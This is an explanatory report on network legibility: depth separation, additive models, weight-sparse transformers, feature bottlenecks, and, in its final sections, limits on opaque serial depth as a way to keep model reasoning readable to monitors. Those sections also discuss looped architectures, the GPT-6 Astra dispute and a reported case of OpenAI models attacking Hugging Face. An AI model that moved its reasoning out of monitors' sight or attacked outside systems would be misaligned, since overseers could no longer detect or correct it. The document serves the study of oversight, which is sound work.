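Barceló and colleagues look for a difference between shallow and deep networks using parameterized complexity, which treats the number of allowed changes, k, separately from the size of the network. Suppose ten guards must be placed at a town's 1,000 junctions so that every street has a guard at one end or the other. There are about 10^23 ways to place them, but it is enough to pick an unguarded street, try a guard at each end, and repeat. This takes at most 2^10 = 1,024 attempts, and a larger town makes each attempt slower but does not raise this limit. Many other problems seem to have no shortcut of this kind, and theorists sort them into levels of difficulty.

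For networks with 3t + 3 layers, the minimum-change question is at least as hard as level t and no harder than level 3t + 7. The question is therefore no harder than level 10 for networks of 6 layers (t = 1) and at least as hard as level 11 for networks of 36 layers (t = 11). If each level is strictly harder than the one before, the question is strictly harder for 36 layers than for 6.

Theorists believe that the levels differ but have not proved it. The theorem also requires weights with few digits and covers only the minimum-change question. It concerns the hardest networks of each depth, which may not resemble trained ones. It can't show that the question is harder at 12 layers than at 6, or that it is easy at 6. Barceló and colleagues call the result a comparison between a formal notion and folk wisdom.

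### Results on trees, additive models and whole datasets

Having few layers can even make explanations harder to compute if it means having more parts. Bassan, Amir and their co-authors show this for decision trees that vote. Their methods check combinations of leaves, the end points of the trees. Three trees with 1,000 leaves each have a billion combinations, while 100 trees with two leaves each have about 10^30, although they have only 200 leaves in all. For ease of explanation, Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend a few deeper trees over many shallow ones. (The smallest sufficient reason is an exception, since it is hard to find even for a single tree.)

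A depth cap does help in some additive models, which add up separate functions of one input each. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) show in *Additive Models Explained* that when inputs vary continuously, finding the minimum change is fast if each function is a spline (a curve given as a list of simple pieces) but hard if each is a ReLU network. Finding it requires the highest and lowest values of each function, and a deep network with one input can have exponentially many pieces, as the sawtooth does. A network with a single hidden layer has few enough pieces to list. When each input can take only a few values, the type of function makes no difference, because one can try them all.

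How easy a network is to explain can depend more on the question asked about it than on its number of layers. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, look for a set of input features that largely determines a model's outputs across a whole dataset, instead of for a single decision. Take a model that outputs 1 if at least one of two random bits is 1. For the input (1, 0), three quarters of random inputs lead to the same output. Fixing the second bit at 0 lowers that share to a half, so fixing a bit can make a single decision look less certain. Averaged over all four inputs, fixing the second bit at each input's own value raises the share from 5/8 to 3/4.

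Fixing more inputs never lowers this average, so one can start with all the inputs fixed and free them one by one until freeing any other would make the average too low. This is fast for a network of any depth, although the same task is hard for a single decision.

### What happens to the missing steps

All these results measure effort relative to model size. A designer who caps depth has to compare networks that compute the same function, and these can differ enormously in size.

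The sawtooth with ten folds needs 20 units in ten layers, or about 1,024 in one. The deep network is easy to explain because it repeats one fold ten times, and you can check after each layer that the output is a sawtooth with twice as many pieces. The shallow network is a list of the points where the slope changes, spaced 1/1,024 apart. No unit in it corresponds to a fold, and the simpler sawtooths don't appear as intermediate outputs.

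A careful reader would still notice that the creases are evenly spaced and alternate in direction, and could summarise all of them in a sentence, so width alone does not make a network unreadable. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) describes a feedforward layer whose many units together approximate an integral, much as adding up thin strips approximates the area under a curve. The paper measures understanding by how little computation it takes to check what the layer does, so trying every possible input counts as no understanding. By that standard, a single sentence that describes a thousand units is a very good explanation.

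Where a depth separation applies, the function always has a short description, because the small deep network is one. But someone who has only the wide network must rediscover that description, including intermediate steps that no unit in the wide network represents. A trained network's weights would be less regular than those in the sawtooth example, making the pattern harder to see.

The wide network also repeats work that the deep one does once. In Safran's hierarchy, it has to build the same pattern separately in nearly every region to come close to the target. For 50 inputs, it has more than 11 trillion units, and reading them at one per second would take about 350,000 years.

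Logical rules have the same problem, even though each rule is clear. Suppose a two-layer logic network has to decide whether an odd number of 20 conditions are true. Each hidden unit is a rule that must mention all 20 conditions, because a rule that left one out would accept both odd and even cases. Each rule covers only one combination, so the network needs 2^19 = 524,288 rules. A deeper network can keep a running answer and update it 19 times in the same way. A reader would have to study many of the two-layer network's rules to guess that it checks for an odd number.

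A long list is still better for some questions, such as finding the highest point of a function between two inputs. One can go through the list of the function's pieces, while a deep network may require a search through exponentially many pieces. *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (2011) compares ways of writing logical formulas by how short they are and which questions a computer can answer quickly with them. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) warns that converting a model into a standard form of this kind can make it exponentially longer, and often does in practice.

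Depth therefore hides structure when a network spreads a simple computation over many layers, or when we want to know the function's overall shape, but it reveals structure when the layers correspond to steps that the task reuses. Limiting depth does not simplify the task. In *Pando* (2026), automated auditors tried to work out decision rules that models had learned. Most exceeded 95% accuracy when the rule was a decision tree of depth 1, but at depth 4 every method scored 57–61%. These depths describe the rule, not the network, and a shallower network would have to compute the same rule.

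A designer can get some idea of which case applies by training a shallow network and seeing how large it must be to match the deep one. If a small one is enough, the extra layers were probably not needed, and removing them leaves less to explain. If even a much wider shallow network falls short, as in Urban and colleagues' image experiments, that suggests the deep network's layers compute intermediate steps worth examining.

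## The cost of additive structure, sparse weights and feature bottlenecks

Limiting the inputs to each part of a network can make it more legible without removing layers. These limits have different drawbacks from a depth cap. An additive structure prevents a network of any size from representing some simple functions, while sparse weights and feature bottlenecks mostly increase the compute needed for training.

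### What a sum cannot express

An additive model with inputs x₁, …, x_d outputs f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d) plus a constant. *FlagGAM* (2026) describes the main modern versions. Explainable Boosting Machines learn each function with many small decision trees, and neural additive models use a separate neural network, which can have any depth, for each input.

Depth doesn't help an additive model when the effect of one input depends on another. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent, each is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the target is x₁x₂. An additive model outputs g(x₁) + h(x₂).

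1. The average of x₁x₂·g(x₁) is the average of x₁g(x₁) times the average of x₂, which is 0. The same holds for h, so the target is uncorrelated with anything the model can output.
2. The average squared error is therefore 1 plus the average of (g + h)², where the 1 is the average of (x₁x₂)².
3. This is smallest when g + h is always 0, so the best additive model ignores its inputs and has an error of 1.

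Making the networks for g and h wider or deeper does not change this. Without the additive restriction, two ReLU units are enough, because x₁x₂ = |x₁ + x₂| − 1.

Many additive models also include functions of two inputs. These can express x₁x₂ but not x₁x₂x₃, and in general a model whose terms each use at most k inputs misses every product of more than k random signs. On the eight-input deep quadratic function from the discussion of learning, functions of one input explain none of the variance, functions of two explain a third, and functions of four explain two thirds. With 100 inputs, there are 4,950 pairs to plot and about 3.9 million groups of four, and a function of four inputs can't be plotted on paper.

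Real inputs are rarely signs that take the values +1 and −1 equally often, and this helps additive models a lot. If x₁ and x₂ are still independent but each is +1 nine times out of ten, an additive model explains 78% of the variance of x₁x₂. It does this well because each input is nearly always +1, and the product then equals the other input.

### Additive models on real data

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that it is a "myth" that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her argument mainly concerns structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for age and number of past crimes. On such data, she writes, there is often no significant difference in accuracy between deep networks and much simpler models, including short lists of rules and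 additive models.

Rudin describes a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Being able to interpret the results helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data arose, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. Rudin also discusses COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. She reports that three rules about age and past crimes are as accurate as COMPAS, which requires more than 130 factors.

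Later work mostly supports this for tabular data. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) cites earlier comparisons in which Explainable Boosting Machines were about as accurate as leading methods that combine many decision trees. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that additive models remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets, but perform worse when interactions among many inputs dominate. It also notes that boosted decision trees generally outperform deep networks on tabular data, so matching a neural network is not a very demanding test.

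The most accurate additive models may not be legible. Koike (2026) points out in *BAM* that the two-input functions learned by Explainable Boosting Machines are often too irregular for a practitioner to interpret or check against domain knowledge. Koike's alternative restricts each of these functions to a single smooth bump. On six benchmarks, it was about as accurate as additive models without two-input functions and came close to those with unrestricted ones. Some of the accuracy credited to interpretable models may therefore come from functions that people can't interpret.

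None of this carries over to photographs or text. In a table, people have already chosen columns that each mean something on their own. A single pixel gives almost no information about whether a photograph shows a dog, so an additive model of pixels would be close to the x₁x₂ case. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning has major advantages in computer vision.

### Training a transformer with few weights

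Language models need interactions between tokens, but they may not need as many connections as they usually have. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers in which most weights are zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, a single neuron typically responds to many unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by spreading each feature across many neurons. Spreading features this way is much harder when each neuron has only a few connections.

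The training method is simple:

1. Training starts with all weights free. After every step, the procedure keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero.
2. The number it keeps falls steadily over the first half of training until it reaches the target.
3. Each step still updates all the weights, including those at zero, so a weight can return if an update makes it large enough.
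4. Every neuron keeps at least four nonzero weights, which makes it less likely to stop responding to anything.

Gao and colleagues trained the models, most of which had eight blocks, on Python code. They then wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for a circuit, the smallest part of the model that can do the task alone. To find it, they trained a mask that selects which nodes (neurons and individual entries of the vectors) to keep, and froze every other node at its average value. The target loss was 0.15 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. They measured the circuit's size by counting the nonzero weights that connect the remaining nodes.

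Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in dense models with a similar loss on Python code. The circuit for closing quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second's output, which determines the closing mark.

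Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. This average falls as the number of tokens grows, so the explanation predicts that the model will fail on long nested lists. The model did fail on them, as did dense models of similar ability. This successful prediction is much better evidence of understanding than a small circuit alone, though Gao and colleagues analysed only three circuits by hand, chose them for their apparent simplicity and spent about a day on each.

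### The price of sparse weights

When the total number of weights is fixed, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but raises the loss. A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and a lower loss, because it has more ways to place the same connections and each neuron needs fewer of them. Gao and colleagues could not scale these models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable.

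The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. GPUs are built to multiply large, regular blocks of numbers, and the part of the chip that can skip scattered zeros is much slower. On Nvidia's H100, it manages about 60 trillion operations per second, compared with 989 trillion for regular blocks. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls this a "terrible cost" but accepts it because the sparse models' circuits are so clean.

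Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely to match the most capable models. They hope instead to use sparse models to study dense ones. In a first test, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned maps between their vectors. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used the maps to make the corresponding change in the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write a single mark where a double one belonged.

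### Whether the circuits are real

A small circuit that does a task may not be how the full model does it. Drori (2026), *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment on short English sentences and tested the search on a nonsense task, where the right next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95% accurate. The real task of choosing between "he" and "she" took about ten nodes.

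In another test, the full model usually chose the right pronoun even when a sentence had two names of the same gender, but many of the extracted circuits almost never did. Drori had set the removed nodes to zero, and suspects that setting them to their averages might have given more faithful, though larger, circuits. The criticism applies to the circuit search, not to sparse training, and Drori also found that sparse models usually have smaller circuits.

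Whether sparse weights make circuits smaller also depends on how researchers measure the circuits. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, removed 70% or 90% of the weights from trained image transformers and looked for the circuit behind each class of image. These circuits had about a third and a ninth as many weights, respectively, as those in the dense model, but only because the whole network had fewer weights. The dense model's circuits contained 15% of its nodes, and the pruned models' circuits contained 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points more.

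The 16-fold reduction is also measured in weights, so the same objection could apply to it. But when Drori counted nodes instead, the sparse models still had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, with mixed results on the third. Training with few weights therefore seems to simplify the computation in a way that removing weights afterwards doesn't, at least on simple language tasks.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoid choosing a task at all. They ask when a single weight matters:

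1. They set one weight to zero and record the tokens at which the model's predictions change most.
2. A language model reads those passages and writes up to 100 candidate rules, such as "the token is *import* or *from*".
3. They restore the weight only where a rule holds. A good rule recovers at least 75% of the weight's effect, while restoring the weight everywhere else recovers at most 25%. The rule may hold for no more than half of all tokens.
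4. They repeat the test on ten new samples of text and count only weights whose rule reliably passes.

| Model | Pass on one new sample | Pass reliably on ten |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover nonzero weights only. The two models trained on simple stories have the same architecture, so the difference between 9.6% and 1.5% is good evidence that sparsity helps. But even in the best model, about 85% of the weights have no reliable rule. Some of these weights may have a role that the rules can't express, since the rules mostly test a token and its neighbours. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes, so a complete set of rules would still not explain the model.

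### Limiting active features

A less demanding approach leaves the weights dense and limits how many features can be active at once. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-block model on children's stories with 8,192 neurons in each feedforward part, only eight of which can be active for any token. They measured legibility by having a language model describe what activates a neuron and then predict from that description where the neuron would be active. The predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing.

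The dense model needed only 1,024 neurons per block to reach that loss, an eighth as many. But the curve that Korznikov and colleagues fitted to 35 models implies that reducing the active neurons from 64 to eight requires only about 2.3 times the width for the same loss.

*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) scales a similar idea to 1.3 billion parameters. A bottleneck before every feedforward layer replaces each token's vector with a weighted sum of a few directions from a very large fixed dictionary. Each direction stands for one possible feature, and the network learns to use it during training.

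Storing and searching such a dictionary in every block would normally take too much memory and computation, so the model computes directions when it needs them. It writes a feature's number in binary. For each entry of the direction, it counts the 1s in a fixed selection of those bits. The entry is positive if the count is even and negative if it is odd. Feature 5 is 101 in binary, so an entry that uses the first and third bits is positive, while one that uses only the third is negative. The "parity" in the name refers to this calculation, and the network doesn't have to learn a parity function. For vectors with 1,024 entries, this gives about a million directions, any two of which are almost perpendicular.

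The bottleneck scores a first group of features by how well they match the vector, keeps the best matches, then scores only a fixed set of their "children". After two or three levels, it rebuilds the vector from the features that remain.

| Model | Tokens needed for equal loss | Time per token | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 million parameters, two levels | 9.4 times | 1.47 times | 13.8 times |
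| 1.3 billion parameters, two levels | 6.7 times | 1.22 times | 8.2 times |

All figures are relative to a dense model of the same size, and the last column is the product of the other two. Mack and colleagues report a ratio of 8 to 14 at 1.3 billion parameters, but in their own measurements the 14 comes from the smaller model. The ratio may therefore fall with scale, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The larger dense model also reached the matching loss after only 3 billion tokens, so the ratio could differ in a longer training run.

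In return, the feedforward part can use only the features in the bottleneck, so the list of features includes everything it acts on. The usual alternative is a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained afterwards to break a dense model's vectors into features. Those features may not be the ones the model uses. On three known circuits, Mack and colleagues could change the model's answer by editing fewer bottleneck features than sparse autoencoder features. But descriptions of the bottleneck features were less accurate, scoring 0.80 compared with 0.86 and 0.89 for two kinds of autoencoder.

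The bottleneck also applies only to the feedforward part of each block. Attention receives the full vectors, because placing a bottleneck before it made the features harder to interpret in early experiments. A reader can therefore list what each feedforward part received, but not everything that attention moved between tokens.

### One bottleneck at the end

A bottleneck limits a network much less if it is the only one. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Guide Labs. The model has a layer of concepts between its last block and its output. This layer is trained on a library of more than 33,000 concepts that people can name, and it has extra room for information that the library doesn't cover. The score of each possible token is the sum of the concepts' contributions and a remainder.

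This is again an additive model, but it adds quantities that a deep network has already computed. It can represent x₁x₂ because the earlier blocks can compute the product and pass it on as a single feature. Madsen and colleagues found that the concept layer adds a small penalty that stays fixed as the model scales. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

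The concept layer reduces performance only slightly because the blocks below it are as unrestricted as in any other model. A reader can find out which concepts made a word likely, but not how the model arrived at them. If the model solves a problem in many steps before the bottleneck, the concepts may contain only the result.

Some of this legibility may be possible without restricting the architecture. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the feedforward neurons of ordinary language models are as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders provide, and they use these neurons to trace circuits. A fair test of a restricted architecture should therefore compare it with the best methods for interpreting dense models, which are also improving.

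### Why sparse connections need layers

Sparse weights can conflict with a cap on depth. Suppose every unit reads at most s values from the layer before it. The output then depends on at most s units in the last hidden layer, on at most s² units in the layer before that, and on at most s^L inputs after L layers. If it depends on all n inputs, s^L must be at least n, so

L ≥ log n / log s

With 1,024 inputs and s = 4, the network needs at least five layers, because 4⁵ = 1,024.

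| Values each unit reads | Layers for 1,024 inputs | Layers for about a million inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 4 | 5 | 10 |
| 7 | 4 | 8 |
| 32 | 2 | 4 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 2 |

Unlike the depth separation theorems, this bound does not require an unusual target function or input distribution, and it holds for any width and activation function. It applies even to the average of 1,024 numbers, which a single dense unit can compute. It is only a minimum, so a complicated function may need many more layers.

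The count changes in a transformer because an attention head with very few nonzero weights can still take input from the whole text. The bracket circuit, for example, averages over all the tokens in a single layer. That average gives the share of tokens that are open brackets but not their positions, and following a chain of lookups still takes several layers or written steps.

The count still applies within a token's vector, in a modified form. A block adds its result to the vector, so after the feedforward part each entry depends on its own old value and on up to s neurons, each of which takes input from up to s entries. Each new entry therefore depends on at most s² + 1 old ones, or 17 for s = 4, so three feedforward parts are enough to combine 1,024 entries, and attention can mix them further. Normalisation also makes each entry depend slightly on all the others, because it divides every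 entry by the overall size of the vector. The four weights per neuron in Gao and colleagues' models are a minimum, so some of their neurons can combine entries faster.

A feedforward network whose output depends on a large number of inputs, n, can't have both few layers and few connections per unit. With L layers, some unit must take at least n^(1/L) values, so halving the number of layers squares this minimum, just as it squares the width of a sawtooth network. Rudin cites the classic estimate that people can keep seven things in mind at once, give or take two. If each unit takes at most seven values, a network with 1,024 inputs needs at least four layers. With three layers, some unit must take at least 11 values, and with two layers, at least 32.

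## Limits on computation between readable steps

A cap on computation between readable steps lets a language model reason for as long as it needs, provided the reasoning keeps passing through text. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that people's ability to search this text for signs that a model intends to misbehave may be fragile, and they urged developers to consider how their decisions affect it. Setting a cap requires a way to measure the longest stretch of unreadable computation.

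### Measuring the unread stretch

Brown-Cohen and colleagues define opaque serial depth by breaking a model's computation into simple operations. Each operation either applies a function such as ReLU to one number or combines two numbers, for example by adding them, multiplying them or picking the larger. Some points in the computation count as readable, normally the tokens the model reads and writes. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations from one readable point to the next.

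Their worked example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four ReLU units each, one output and no biases:

1. Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies the ReLU. The four units work in parallel, so this takes 2 operations in sequence.
2. Each unit in the second hidden layer multiplies its four inputs by weights in parallel (1 operation), adds the products in pairs and then adds the two sums (2), and applies the ReLU (1). This makes 4.
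3. The output multiplies four numbers by weights (1) and adds the products (2), which makes 3.

The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Width adds little to it, because adding n numbers in pairs takes only log₂ n steps, rounded up. With 1,024 units in each hidden layer instead of four, the total would be 25.

The 9 is an upper bound, because depth is formally defined as the depth of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Finding this circuit is likely to be intractable for a real model, but it is easy for the example. The network computes a piecewise-linear function from one number to another, and the definition allows any such function as a single operation, so the true depth is 1. The same is true of a sawtooth with any number of folds. The measure is therefore informative only when a model has to combine many numbers, as language models do.

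Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds by hand for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google.

| Model | Blocks | Width | Upper bound at full text length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 1,152 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 2,560 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 3,840 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 5,376 | 11,662 |

Each block of the smallest model adds about 170 operations, most of which sum long lists of numbers. Doubling the length of the text adds only 8 operations to that model's total.

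These figures depend heavily on the counting rules. An automatic tool that Brown-Cohen and colleagues released gives 5,728 for the smallest model. Sheffield and colleagues get 1,954 because they count any function of two 32-bit numbers as one operation, which lets them merge many steps. Figures for different models are comparable only if they come from the same method.

The table leaves out constant factors, which are far smaller than the differences between architectures. L is the number of layers (120 in the example, from 60 blocks), D is the width (4,096), T is the number of tokens (8,192) and C is the number of reasoning steps (4,096).

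| Architecture | Opaque serial depth | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with written reasoning | L(log T + log D) | 3,000 |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) log D | About 100,000 |
| Latent reasoning | L·C(log T + log D) | About 12 million |
| Unreadable memory kept between conversations | No bound | – |

A recurrent network passes a hidden state from each token to the next, so a chain of operations can run along the whole text. In latent reasoning, the model feeds its final vector back into its first layer instead of writing a token. Each such step adds a full pass through the model to the chain.

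Some recurrent designs add much less depth than the table suggests. Mamba, a well-known example, normally runs one token at a time, but Sheffield and colleagues point out that an equivalent parallel calculation adds depth that grows only with the logarithm of the sequence length. Transformers can use a similar shortcut to track cups as someone rearranges them.

### Which steps count as readable

The choice of readable points matters more than the counting rules. Besides their question-answering test, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest looking at how the model learned to produce the information at a point. A model that learned to write by imitating people will tend to use words as people do, though heavy training for other purposes could weaken this tendency.

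Sheffield and colleagues turn this idea into a rule. Outputs count as readable if they meet three conditions:

1. The model first learned to produce them by imitating material that people understand, which includes code and images as well as prose.
2. Virtually all the possible outputs come from that early training or have a fixed meaning, such as the marker for the end of a text.
3. Nobody has modified the model to treat the outputs as a different kind of data.

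Training also must not pass gradients back through a readable step, because they would change the step to suit later layers, regardless of what it means to people. The table applies the rule to several designs. One pass is a single run through all the model's blocks.

| Design | Longest unread stretch |
|---|---|
| Written reasoning, including written memories and messages between agents | 1 pass |
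| All blocks run k times before each token | k passes |
| 1,000 vectors fed back instead of tokens | 1,000 passes |
| 1,000 tokens from a newly invented vocabulary | 1,000 passes |
| 1,000 weighted mixtures of ordinary tokens | 1,000 passes |

The two groups disagree about the last row. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would still treat such mixtures as readable, because they consist of ordinary tokens and the training is unchanged. For such a model, the two definitions would give results that differ by a factor of 1,000.

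Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, never changes this depth, even if it turns the written reasoning into gibberish. Sheffield and colleagues chose a measure with this property so that a company can calculate the depth before training begins. But a model can stay under any cap on this depth and still write reasoning that nobody can follow.

For a standard transformer with L blocks, width d and a text of S tokens, they give the approximation

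depth ≈ L·(4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

A model with 60 blocks, a width of 8,192 and a million-token text has a depth of about 60 × (52 + 20 + 17) = 5,340. Doubling the width adds 240, while doubling the number of blocks adds 5,340. Within the standard design, capping opaque serial depth is therefore nearly the same as capping the number of blocks.

Sheffield and colleagues examined open-weight models with written reasoning and found none with a depth above 17,000. Depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters a model uses for each token. If this continues and training computation keeps growing fivefold a year, they expect depth to rise by about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years.

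Two recent Chinese models are unusually deep for their number of layers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro repeatedly rescales small tables of 16 numbers, which over its 61 layers adds 12,200 operations to its depth, most of the total. The rescaling uses no learned weights and could not hold any reasoning, so Sheffield and colleagues attribute the high figure to a flaw in their definition. Kimi-K3's extra depth comes from a recurrent form of attention, which they find somewhat concerning.

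Sheffield and colleagues argue for reporting a model's unread depth because the misconduct overseers fear most, developing and revising a strategy against human control, seems to take many dependent steps. A model with little unread depth would have to do some of that work in writing. A company with a secret design could also report its depth as a multiple of a public model's without revealing much else. Direct tests of what a model can do without writing are closer to the real concern, but their results depend on the choice of tasks and on how hard the testers push the model, and are available only after training. Sheffield and colleagues see the depth figure as a complement to these tests.

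### The double role of depth separation

The theorems about shallow networks are not evidence against this cap, because a model under it can still do a long computation by writing more. This takes more tokens and time, and it limits how much information about intermediate results each step can pass on. Gemma 3 1B picks each token from a vocabulary of 262,144, so a token carries at most 18 bits. Latent reasoning would instead feed back a vector of 1,152 entries of 16 bits each, or 18,432 bits, which is 1,024 times as many. A model may therefore need many tokens to write down what one vector could hold.

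The same kind of theorem is needed to show that the cap achieves anything:

1. Suppose every circuit of reasonable size for some task has a depth greater than D.
2. A model with an opaque serial depth of at most D can't do the task between two readable steps.
3. If the model does the task anyway, some intermediate result must have passed through its text.

The argument for capping unread depth starts with a lower bound on depth. If modest width could always replace depth, a wide model could do any amount of reasoning in one pass, and the cap would guarantee little. Modest width does replace depth for some tasks. For example, two layers can distinguish one ring of n nodes from two rings if the width is proportional to n. The case against ordinary depth caps and the case for this one are both stronger if width is a poor substitute for depth.

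Most complexity theorists think that shallow circuits cannot solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite planning in Markov decision processes, where someone must choose a series of actions with partly random results. An ordinary computer can solve such problems in polynomial time, but under widely believed conjectures, no circuit can if its depth grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. Sheffield and colleagues rely on the same belief when their definition allows circuits of up to 10^26 gates. Nobody has proved it, and the natural proofs barrier helps to explain why.

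Even if the conjectures are true, they describe growth and don't determine what happens at a particular size. Gemma 3's longest text is 128,000 tokens, which has a base-2 logarithm of about 17. The upper bound on depth for the largest Gemma 3 model is 11,662, nearly 700 times as much, and no known result identifies a practical task that needs more depth than this. The argument is most convincing for tasks with tens of thousands of steps that no shortcut can combine, and it gives no reason to expect the model to write out intermediate steps when a task has only a few dozen of them.

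An upper bound on depth suits the argument, since the true depth cannot exceed it. It is less useful for ranking models, because a higher bound doesn't mean that a model can reason further without writing, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rescaling shows.

A lower bound also guarantees only that information passes through the text. A transformer that evaluates a circuit by writing one token per gate produces a string of 0s and 1s, from which a reader could learn almost nothing about the purpose of the computation. Language models usually write something more informative because they learned from human writing, but no theorem guarantees that they will continue to do so.

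Rewording a model's reasoning while keeping the meaning can help test whether the model relies on something other than what the words mean to people. If the model does worse, it may rely on something else, though unfamiliar phrasing can also cause a drop. Sheffield and colleagues report that rewording moderately lowers the performance of models that weren't trained to handle it. They also describe an experiment in which Anthropic trained a model on a stronger model's reasoning, either original or reworded, and found similar performance. This suggests that most of the useful content was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

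### Looped transformers

Looping (also called recurrent depth) reuses a transformer's blocks, so two passes through 60 blocks give the same depth as 120 separate blocks but need only half the parameters. The two passes take as much computation as the 120 blocks would, so looping mainly saves memory.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The 4th Dimension for Scaling Model Size*, measured what the extra passes contribute. They repeated the layers of small transformers in three orders, which for layers A, B and C are AABBCC, ABCABC and ABCCBA.

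In the knowledge test, models with 5 to 20 million parameters had to memorise a sequence of about 640,000 random tokens. Models with more parameters stored more of it, but repeating layers made almost no difference. In the reasoning test, models trained on 500,000 synthetic arithmetic word problems attempted 500 new ones that each took 15 operations.

| Model | Parameters | Effective depth | Accuracy |
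|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers | 50 million | 4 | 46.3% |
| 4 layers, repeated as a cycle | 50 million | 12 | 62.05% |
| 12 layers | 150 million | 12 | 61.15% |

On these problems, four layers used three times did as well as twelve separate ones, and the looped model's lead of 0.9 points on 500 problems could be due to chance. More repetition did not always help, and in one case accuracy was lower at an effective depth of 32 than at 16. The models also wrote out their solutions step by step, so the experiment shows that looping improves reasoning but doesn't measure how much written reasoning it can replace. Zhu and colleagues say they have not established whether the gains carry over to very large models trained on ordinary text.

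Larger looped models have mostly used few passes. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, a September 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, includes a literature survey that an AI model compiled for the post's author. Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters, averaged 32 passes in training and could use 64 afterwards. A later model, Ouro, used four, and Loopie, the largest in the survey at 20 billion parameters, used two. Researchers had long found that, for the same amount of computation, adding parameters helps more than adding passes. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka reports a similar result for Nanbeige 4.2, an open-weight model. Its developers found that two passes gave the best trade-off, because further passes brought barely any gain and made training much slower.

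If few passes remain the best choice, looping will increase unread depth only moderately. But looping makes a large increase much easier to try. Adding separate blocks makes a model more expensive to train, and adding them afterwards requires more training. In some looped designs, though, developers can increase the number of passes after training.

One variant of the looped transformer, which shares stored vectors between passes, removes the limit almost entirely. In an ordinary looped transformer, the early passes for a token can't use results from the late passes for previous tokens. Sheffield and colleagues note that sharing makes this possible, so results can return to an early stage without going through text. With ten passes through 20 blocks, the longest unread chain would normally be 200 blocks, but with sharing it could approach 200,000 blocks over 1,000 tokens. The number of passes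 per token is therefore not enough to determine the opaque serial depth.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra, a model it was about to release. OpenAI has not published the design or denied the report. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that the news, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*).

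Kahn (2026) reported other objections in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the company seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called the technique "potentially reckless" and pointed out that investigators had relied on written reasoning to work out how several OpenAI models came to attack the company Hugging Face in July. Several experts worried less about Astra itself than that competitors might copy the technique and take it further.

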